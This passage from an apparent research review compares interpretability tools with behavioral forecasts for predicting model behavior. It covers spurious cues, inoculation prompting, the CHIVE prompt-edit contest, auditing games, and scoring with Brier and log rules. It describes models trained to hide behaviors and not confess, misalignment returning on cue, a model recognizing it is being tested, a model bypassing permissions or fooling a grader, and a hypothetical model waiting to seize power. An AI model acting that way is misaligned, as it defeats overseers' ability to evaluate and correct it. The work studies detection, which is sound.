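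They evaluated heat maps of important pixels, tests for user-defined concepts, and rankings of influential training images. Heat maps could confirm that a classifier relied on a visible tag if the user knew to try images with the tag, but they were poor at revealing reliance on the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier did not rely on it, which would cause false alarms.

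On images without the tag, flawed and sound classifiers produced different heat maps, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4 (1 means identical) for three of the four heat-map methods. But someone with a single classifier has no sound one to compare it with, and the difference doesn't reveal the cue. A response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed another way to compare explanations from flawed and sound models and argued that some methods may detect unknown cues after all.

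Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible spurious cues, people gave a flawed classifier a median rating of 3 if they saw any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject it. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for people who used concept tests, but stayed at 3 with the other two kinds of explanation and at 4 with none.

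The concept tests of 2022 worked only for concepts that the user had already thought of. Sparse autoencoders have since removed that obstacle by supplying a list of features, so the user only has to recognize a suspicious one. In Dolci, this approach revealed problems that no researcher had planted, but it still depends on the list containing the right feature. Repeating the study of 200 people with autoencoder features, and giving some participants a sound model, would show whether people can find an unknown cue without raising too many false alarms.

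### Repairs that need no explanation of the network

The simplest repair is to collect labeled examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer and retrain on them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a few such examples can be enough. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the standard training set. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 74.9% to 92.9%. For a hair-color classifier that relied on gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

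They also trained a network on images where the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds even though the background was enough to classify every training image, much as the wall network had a small weight on the coin. Its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, probably helped. But when a simple handwritten digit always matched a much harder distinction, between cars and trucks, the researchers could not recover the harder property well from the network's activations. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that retrained classifiers could still be susceptible to spurious cues.

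Inoculation prompting does not need balanced labels, which the hard version of the problem rules out, but someone must be able to describe the cue. During training, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, so that there is less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. They leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data where reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive and the rest were not. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food, did much worse.

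Wichers and colleagues could partly predict which instructions would work by testing them on the original model before training. The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behavior, the better it tended to work, with a correlation of 0.90 for the reviews and 0.57 to 0.69 in three other cases. This method uses only the model's behavior to forecast how training will generalize. It failed for a model that did not follow instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter. In one experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

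Mai and Kaczér (2026) show in *ContextLift* that developers can sometimes break a correlation without knowing what it is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice mixed with ordinary safe conversations. The model seemed aligned, but misalignment returned when a question followed a sentence about the user's situation that resembled those in the bad-advice data. The safe conversations had never contained such sentences, so their presence predicted a bad answer. To fix this, Mai and Kaczér copied such sentences from the bad-advice prompts into half of the safe examples and left the answers unchanged. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the cue is present.

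| Added to the training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Safe examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Safe examples, half with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Safe examples, half with sentences from the training prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

This method requires no labels or access to activations, and one based on internals should have to improve on it. It works here because the right answer to the copied question is already known and doesn't change when a sentence about the user is added. It covers only cues that appear in the training prompts, and the model still gave bad security advice when asked for it.

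### Forecasting when a suppressed behavior will return

Inoculation can leave a similar hidden condition. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so in 90% of answers when the researchers restored the inoculation instruction. A developer would want to know which other prompts have this effect.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares internal and text-based forecasts of how often different prompts elicit misaligned answers from a fine-tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction.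 For other prompts, the internal forecast was based on how close the model's activations just before answering were to their average on the training examples. The text forecast was based on how similar a separate text-embedding model rated the prompt and the original instruction.

| Behavior and model size | Rank correlation, activations | Rank correlation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
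| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The activations clearly did better, but the text baseline was weak. In the experiment on capitals, text similarity pointed the wrong way, perhaps because some prompts told the model not to use capitals and so shared most of their meaning and many of their words with "You always capitalize your responses". A language model asked to predict each prompt's effect would not make that mistake. It might still miss stranger cases. For example, Kwon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "You write secure code" brought misalignment back in an inoculated model.

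## Designing a fair contest between internal and behavioral forecasts

Many of the comparisons so far gave one side an advantage. In the inoculation prompting comparison, the activation-based forecast beat a text forecast that measured only how similar two prompts were. The text monitor beat two lie-detection probes, but it could read reasoning that always contained the evidence. A contest measures the uplift from internal access fairly only if both forecasters otherwise have the same evidence and resources.

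### Early tests with human forecasters

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this. They asked 32 students to predict the outputs of two classifiers, one for whether a movie review was positive and one for whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students predicted outputs for new inputs before and after seeing explanations of other examples. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the output would change if someone altered an input, with and without an explanation of the original output.

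Hase and Bansal took four precautions that earlier studies had not combined:

- The explained examples were different from the test cases, because an explanation often gives away the output it explains.
- They measured each student's accuracy without explanations, so that they could see what the explanations added.
- They balanced the cases the classifier got right and wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer.
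- Students had to answer every case, so a method could not look good by covering only a few easy ones.

Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference. LIME, which approximates a classifier near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points from a baseline of 71%. A method that pointed to similar known cases raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points from 63%. The other 18 comparisons were not statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so asking people whether an explanation is useful cannot replace testing how well they predict.

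### From a question to a frozen forecast

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger contest with language models as the forecasters. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behavior in a chat model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma 3 27B said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

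A contest should fix the question and the outcome at the start, so that nobody can reinterpret them after seeing the result. CHIVE uses one yes-or-no question to detect each behavior and keeps it the same for every edit. The forecaster estimates the probability that a given edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded anything in between. With 30 replies per prompt, the difference between two measured rates can have a standard error of about 13 points, so leaving a gap makes wrong labels less likely. But it also removes moderate effects, which a forecaster would have to predict in practice.

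The next step is to choose shifts that nobody has used to tune a method. Otherwise, researchers can adjust a method until it fits the test, for example by picking the steering coefficient that gave the best forecast on it. CHIVE's false claims came from edits its investigator thought promising enough to try, so a forecaster could not dismiss them as obviously irrelevant. Karvonen and colleagues tried several tool settings on the same claims they used for scoring. This would have cast doubt on a win for the tools, but the tools failed even with that advantage, which makes the failure more convincing. CHIVE's edits were fairly small changes to ordinary prompts, and a contest about goals would need larger shifts.

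Both sides then need the same transcripts, the same budget and the same forecaster. Otherwise, a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in evidence. In CHIVE's main contest, every forecaster was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 with the same transcript and the same claim. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which models learn hidden decision rules, similarly calculates its tools' outputs on the queries the agents have already made. Budgets are harder to equalize. CHIVE's tool users could make up to five calls before answering, which gave them extra material to think about. If they had won, researchers would have needed a control group that called a useless tool, such as one that read activations from an unrelated conversation.

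Only one side should then get internal access. CHIVE gave each tool user one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a token, with a short description of each.

The forecasters could read activations but not change them. A forecaster who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and editing activations comes close to that. The rule keeps the contest fair, but it excludes some of the most useful internal evidence. In the earlier toy example, swapping one activation between two training runs was enough to distinguish the coin network from the wall network. A contest about goals could allow such swaps if they use only inputs that both sides already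 have.

Finally, the forecasters should commit to their probabilities before anyone runs the test. CHIVE had already measured its outcomes, though neither the forecasters nor the model that described each edit had access to them. This keeps the outcomes from influencing individual predictions, but researchers can still revise a method after seeing its score. Freezing the forecasts first, as OpenAI did before checking GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior, avoids this problem.

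### No uplift from three tools

Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes, effects that did not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. They repeated the contest with two other language models as forecasters. The table lists the AUROCs.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
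| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two made Gemini much worse. Varying the number of tool calls and token positions changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims or with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings and found none that helped.

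The transcript-only forecaster left room for improvement. It scored 0.87 when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, and 0.78 on the claims where its forecasts were uncertain. The tools did not help even on those claims.

### The feature and the behavior, but not the link

Karvonen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the outputs of the natural-language autoencoder. The outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but the transcript already showed both. In 479 cases where the edit changed the behavior, a judge model found an explicit statement of the causal link in only three (0.6%). Checking every token, instead of only those the forecaster had chosen, raised the share to 1.2%.

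Weaker hints appeared in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% of cases where it did not. On their own, they predicted whether the edit mattered with an AUROC of 0.60. But adding them to the transcript-only forecast, which had an AUROC of 0.77 on these claims, improved it by only 0.001.

The tools changed the forecasts, usually toward predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. Its overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

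A plausible description can mislead the forecaster. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behavior. The forecaster had predicted that the change would not matter. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so it concluded that Gemma was naming a celebrity. In another case, the descriptions helped the forecaster recognize that Gemma was repeating a memorized explanation of some code and would do so without the surrounding context.

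*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a related weakness. The descriptions identified the right activation in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one to four false claims, the true description won only 56% to 64% of the time. The researchers had predicted this because training rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, even if some of their claims are false.

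In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the autoencoders to use several layers and positions at once and to make fewer false claims. This improved results on their auditing tests, such as catching a silent fabrication, although longer training sometimes made results worse. Researchers could use CHIVE to test whether the improved version also helps predict behavior.

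A network may also be able to use its own internals in ways that outside tools cannot. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of how edits had changed Qwen's behavior. If Qwen had useful access to its own internal states, it should have predicted these changes better than Llama, but Llama did equally well. The two models also did equally well when trained to predict Llama. An earlier study with the same pair of models had found such an advantage on a narrower task, so the question is still open.

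### From prompt edits to system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools in the investigations it reports in its system cards, which cover the safety of new models. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why their result may not apply to those investigations. First, most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, like the mistake about randomNum. System cards cover more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, which models may represent more clearly. Second, investigators can focus on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE.

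System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. CHIVE does not test such claims directly. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this one is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive. They also recommend separating what the tools revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript, since most case studies in system cards do not.

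### Why the tools did better in auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and an investigator tries to discover it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to confess. The investigator was a language-model agent that could chat with the model and then make ten guesses. Without extra tools, it found the behavior in 35.5% of runs.

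Five tools that read or altered activations helped with some of these models. For models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned it from example conversations instead, success was about 34% with or without the tools. For models that received the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

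The best tool, which did not need internals, had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it raised overall success to 58.0%. The comparison was unequal because each agent's limit of 25,000 tokens excluded tool outputs, so the second model's work did not count toward it. But a developer could actually use this kind of behavioral method.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that internal tools help more in these games than in CHIVE because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of the hidden behavior in a model's activations, even when the prompt is unrelated to it. For a model trained to keep a secret word, one successful strategy is to look for concepts in the activations that don't appear in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so there is no such concept to find. The tasks also differ, because an auditor has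 to discover an unknown behavior, while a CHIVE forecaster already knows the behavior and has to judge a proposed cause.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show how much the results of such games depend on how the model is trained. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven training methods and, for each quirk, adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. *AuditBench* had not controlled for this, so some of its models may have been easier to audit just because they showed their behavior more strongly.

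Even with this control, the models differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. The researchers also distilled each quirk into new models by training them on conversations from the original ones. With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the original models, but only 16.3% for the distilled models and 10.8% for models that had learned the quirk during their normal preference training, which is closer to how an unintended behavior might arise. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that standard fine-tuning data are often written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the original models that distillation does not pass on.

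No training method was reliably the hardest to interpret, and the rankings varied by quirk and model design. A tool's success on one set of deliberately trained models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a behavior that arose by accident. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, including distilled ones, and matched for how strongly they show the behavior. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these differences in larger models is uncertain.

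### Behavior that nobody can bring out

A forecast of a model's behavior can be scored only if someone can elicit that behavior. When a developer can elicit it, though, testing the model is usually easier than interpreting its activations. Internal evidence would be most valuable where no such test is possible, but nobody can score the forecasts in those cases.

*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* describes an extreme case in which two models behave identically on every input that anyone can test, but one is aligned and the other is waiting for a real opportunity to take power. The post argues that their internals might still differ, since only the second model's outputs would depend on whether it believed it was being tested. To confirm a forecast about the second model, researchers would have to create such an opportunity or a convincing imitation of one.

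In a comment on the forum version of the CHIVE study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its authors gives a similar reason for not giving up on the tools. The author had thought they might plausibly help in CHIVE and became less confident in them when they did not. But CHIVE, by design, covers only behavior that someone can explain by editing a prompt. A realistic test in which a model has the chance to kill someone would be much harder to write, so internals might be more useful there for finding out whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test.

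Karvonen and colleagues address this difficulty with a proxy, a contest about questions of the same form whose answers researchers can check. If a tool fails on easy, checkable causes, there is little reason to trust it on hidden ones. That seems right as a default, though hidden cases could differ from checkable ones in ways that favor the tools.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, even if the tools can't show which one is correct. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior to older Claude models, which named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have hinted at them. Still, the result suggests that thinking of the right cause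 was not the main difficulty in those cases.

Changing a model's activations can sometimes bring out behavior that a prompt cannot. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests but had recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations. Researchers can use this method to check a forecast that the model would behave worse if it did not suspect a test. But the altered model may differ from the original in other ways, so its behavior is only indirect evidence of what the original would do.

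Even a correct internal forecast might not persuade anyone to act. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious probe result or decoded thought will not convince people to take costly steps, such as withdrawing a model. They will want to see the AI do something they recognize as bad. The essay acknowledges that internal evidence could help investigators find an input that brings out such behavior, or support one interpretation of an incident over another.

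One reply in the essay's forum discussion is that investigators could follow up when a sufficiently good probe fires, and would then find either clear misbehavior or a false alarm. Following up works when the behavior is hard to find, but not when a model misbehaves only if it has a real opportunity. Another reply compares internal evidence to EEG recordings, which doctors act on even when a patient has no visible symptoms, because certain patterns have proved to be early signs of illness. Redwood's author agrees that a record of success would make internal evidence more convincing, but thinks it would have to include many cases of misalignment in models that people actually use.

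A contest could at least begin such a record. The organizers would need agents whose behavior they can bring out but the forecasters cannot.

### A protocol for forecasting goals

The following protocol uses a game like CoinRun, in which the two candidate goals are reaching the coin and reaching the wall at the end of the level.

1. Fix the question. When the coin and the wall are on opposite sides of the starting point, will a given agent reach the coin first in most of 100 runs? Record runs in which it reaches neither as failures of competence. Choose the scoring rule now as well.
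2. Train 600 agents on levels where the coin is almost always at the wall, and keep only agents that play well. Use several network designs and training methods, including distillation. Check in a pilot that both goals are common and that some training plans can produce either, depending on the random seed. Otherwise a forecaster could read the answer from the plan.
3. Reveal the goals of 200 agents for practice and keep 400 for the test. Reserve some training methods for the test group, to find out whether the forecasts work for agents unlike those in the practice group.
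4. Have a separate team build the hidden environments, with new layouts, sizes and colors. Give every forecaster the same detailed description of them, since a forecast from a mechanism depends on those details.
5. Set up three forecasters as copies of one language model, with the same instructions, computing budget and deadline. All three receive the training plans and the practice results. The behavior forecaster also receives recordings of each test agent on ordinary levels. The internals forecaster receives the agent's weights and its activations from those recorded runs, and the third forecaster receives both.
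6. Keep the weights on the organizers' computers. Forecasters may inspect them and swap activations between recorded runs, but may not run an agent on new levels. Log every request, because anyone who copies the weights could run the test.
7. Add a control, as in the maze contest proposed earlier. Here, repeat the combined forecast with internals from the wrong agent, which should not help.
8. Have an outside party store the forecasts and the code that produced them. Only then run the agents in the hidden environments.
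9. Compare the forecasters agent by agent, because 100 runs of one agent are not 100 independent cases.

The main result is the difference in accuracy between the combined forecaster and the behavior forecaster. If they disagree about a fifth of the agents, the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 percentage points with 100 test agents and 2.2 points with 400. Testing 400 agents is enough to detect an improvement of about 5 points. Training that many is practical, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 small maze agents for one experiment.

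The internals forecaster tests how well someone could predict an agent's goal with little or no record of its behavior. It still has some access to that record, because it can often infer the agent's recorded moves from the last layer. If it does as well as the behavior forecaster but combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't improve the forecast, the internals are redundant for these agents, though they might still help with an agent that nobody has observed. If the combined forecaster does worse than the behavior forecaster, the internal evidence is misleading it, as happened to Gemini in CHIVE.

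The organizers should then repeat the contest after showing the behavior and combined forecasters 20 runs of each test agent on familiar levels with the coin away from the wall. Any uplift in the original contest might disappear once these simple tests have shown which of the two goals each agent pursues. If some remains, it probably comes from agents whose goals change with the layout or the colors. The organizers can check this by comparing results across the hidden environments.

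## Scoring the forecasts

After a contest like the one just described, the organizers compare each forecaster's probabilities with what the agents did to decide whether internal evidence improved the forecasts. Accuracy and AUROC are the usual measures, but neither measures whether the probabilities were right. Karvonen and colleagues used these two for CHIVE, so a tool that only made the probabilities more realistic would have earned little or no credit. Scores that do assess the probabilities are uncommon in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score.

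### Why honest probabilities score best

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an agent will ignore the coin with probability q, but states the probability p. The expected Brier score is

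q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The equation also shows how much a wrong probability worsens the score. If the events that a forecaster rates at 60% happen only 30% of the time, the forecaster's score on those events is on average 0.3² = 0.09 worse than if they had said 30%.

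Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p for forecasting p, and would minimize it by forecasting zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it scores all forecasts on the same side of 50% alike.

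The log score is also strictly proper. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and lower is better. The table shows both scores for an event that happened.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.21 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes the last two forecasts, while the log score doubles. The log score's heavy penalty is appropriate if someone would act differently on a risk of 1 in 100 than on a risk of 1 in 10,000, for example by removing a safeguard. It is a drawback if some outcomes are mislabeled, because one wrong label can dominate the average. The log score also gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens. Williams and colleagues, who used a log-type score for OpenAI's deployment forecasts, avoided this by estimating the rate of a behavior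 seen in K of N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1). A behavior that never appeared in 100,000 simulated replies got a forecast of about 1 in 200,000.

### Skill compared with a baseline

A Brier score means little on its own, because some sets of cases are easier to predict than others. A skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast on the same cases:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score)/(reference score).

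Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones.

AlignmentForecastBench tests forecasts of whether fine-tuning will increase a given failure. The answer was "yes" in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22.3%. A forecaster that always gave a probability of 22.3% would have a Brier score of 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173. The table compares this score with those of two forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested.

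| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination of four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −0.19 |
| Always 22.3% | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0 |

The first two forecasters differ in AUROC by less than the standard error that Chen and colleagues give for the learned combination alone, so a developer could use either to choose which datasets to inspect first. But the constant forecast would have been a better estimate of the actual risk than GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities.

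Nobody would have known the 22.3% in advance, but that makes little difference here. "Yes" was the answer in 24.6% of the cases used to fit the learned combination, and always forecasting 24.6% would have scored 0.174. The choice of reference can still matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol has a skill of 0.18 against a forecaster that always says 50%. Even the learned combination's skill drops to 0.12 against a forecaster that knows how common each failure mode is and scored 0.153. When testing whether internal evidence helps, the reference should be the best behavioral forecast, so that skill is the share of that forecast's error that the internal evidence removed.

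Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference score also depends on what happens. If there is only one case and the reference forecast is 22%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% would maximize their expected skill by saying 7%. This is because the reference has a lower Brier score when the event doesn't happen, so the same error reduces skill more. This incentive becomes negligible with many independent cases, but it is still safer to choose between forecasters by the difference in their Brier scores and use skill to describe the result.

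### Measuring the uplift

Suppose p is the behavior forecaster's probability for a case, r is the probability from the forecaster who also has internal evidence, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The gain on that case is

d = (p − y)² − (r − y)²,

and the uplift is the average of d over all cases. It is positive if internal evidence helped.

Taking the difference case by case removes much of the noise, because both forecasters tend to do badly on the same hard cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

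Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

If two forecasters' scores on the same 400 cases each have a standard deviation of 0.2, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.014 for the difference between their averages. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, a paired comparison reduces the standard error to 0.0045. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise reports that paired analysis of controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller.

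A forecaster can score better by becoming more or less cautious overall, without knowing more about individual cases. In CHIVE, descriptions of activations made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which slightly lowered its overall accuracy. If 90% of the test edits had had no effect, the same change would have raised its accuracy from 74% to 79%, and the descriptions would have looked useful. Organizers can guard against this by recalibrating both forecasters on the practice cases. If events that a forecaster rated 60% likely happened 30% of the time in practice, organizers would treat its 60% forecasts as 30% in the test.

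### A gain that came from one model

The usual standard error assumes that the cases are independent. Forecasts about the same model or dataset are not, because whatever makes one of them easy or hard probably affects the others. Suppose a contest has 400 cases, 80 for each of five models, with these average gains in Brier score:

| Model | Average gain |
|---|---|
| A | 0.08 |
| B | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 |
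| D | 0.00 |
| E | −0.01 |

The uplift is 0.02. If the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√400 = 0.0075, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.035. The interval excludes zero, so internal evidence seems to have helped.

But the contest covers only five models, and most of the gain comes from model A. The five averages have a standard deviation of 0.035, so the standard error is 0.035/√5 = 0.016. With so few models, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from −0.024 to 0.064, so the apparent gain could easily be due to chance.

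Organizers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole models. They draw five models at random from the original five, allowing repeats, recalculate the uplift, and do this thousands of times. About a third of these samples will leave out model A, and the other four models have an average gain of only 0.005.

A sign-flip test is more dependable with so few models. Williams and colleagues used one across their 20 kinds of misbehavior. If internal evidence made no difference, each model's gain would be as likely to be negative as positive. Six of the 32 ways to assign signs to the five gains give an average of at least 0.02, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19.

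Correcting for grouped data often matters. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Chen and colleagues audited GPT-4.1 on 15 failure modes, with 100 conversations each. When they resampled whole failure modes, the confidence intervals became about three times as wide, and it was no longer clear that any version of the fine-tuning had made the model behave worse.

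Their error bars for AlignmentForecastBench do not include this correction. The error bars come from resampling the 426 cases one at a time, although these involve only five models and nine datasets. Cases can share a model, a dataset or both, so a full analysis has to allow for both kinds of grouping. The standard method for doing so can be "seriously unreliable" when there are few groups of either kind, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022). Adding models and datasets therefore helps more than adding questions about the same ones. The analysis of the proposed contest also has to allow for grouping, since agents from one training method may resemble each other.

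The interval in this example includes zero, but it is also compatible with an uplift of 0.06, three times the measured value, so it doesn't show that internals are useless. To conclude that there is no worthwhile uplift, organizers should choose the smallest gain worth having in advance, say 0.01, and check that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Organizers could do the same by running the behavior forecaster twice on identical evidence.

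### Rare outcomes

The behavior people most want to predict is often rare, so a few cases can decide the result. Suppose 5 of 1,000 agents pursue a harmful goal. A forecaster who gives every agent a 0.5% chance of doing so gets a Brier score of 0.00498. A second forecaster gives 25 agents a 20% chance and the rest zero.

| Harmful agents among the 25 | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.20 |
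| 4 | 0.0044 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.0048 | 0.04 |

Whether the forecasts are useful or nearly worthless depends on two agents out of 1,000. Under the log score, missing even one of them would earn the forecaster an infinite penalty, because the forecaster had assigned it a probability of zero. A report on such a contest should give the number of positive cases as well as the total.

Correcting one figure in the OpenAI study changed which forecasting method had the better average score over the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, but the correct figure was 267.7. The correction moved persistence ahead of their simulation and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

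Scoring forecasts only on the cases that went wrong is a poor way to deal with the rarity of failures, because it favors forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 units too high. Over all outcomes, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerated one 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 versus 2.12. Similarly, a forecaster who calls every agent dangerous will look accurate if we score only the dangerous agents.

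*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Among all the agents that a forecaster gave about a 20% chance of misbehaving, about 20% should misbehave. This check can reveal exaggerated forecasts because it also counts the agents that turned out to be harmless.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

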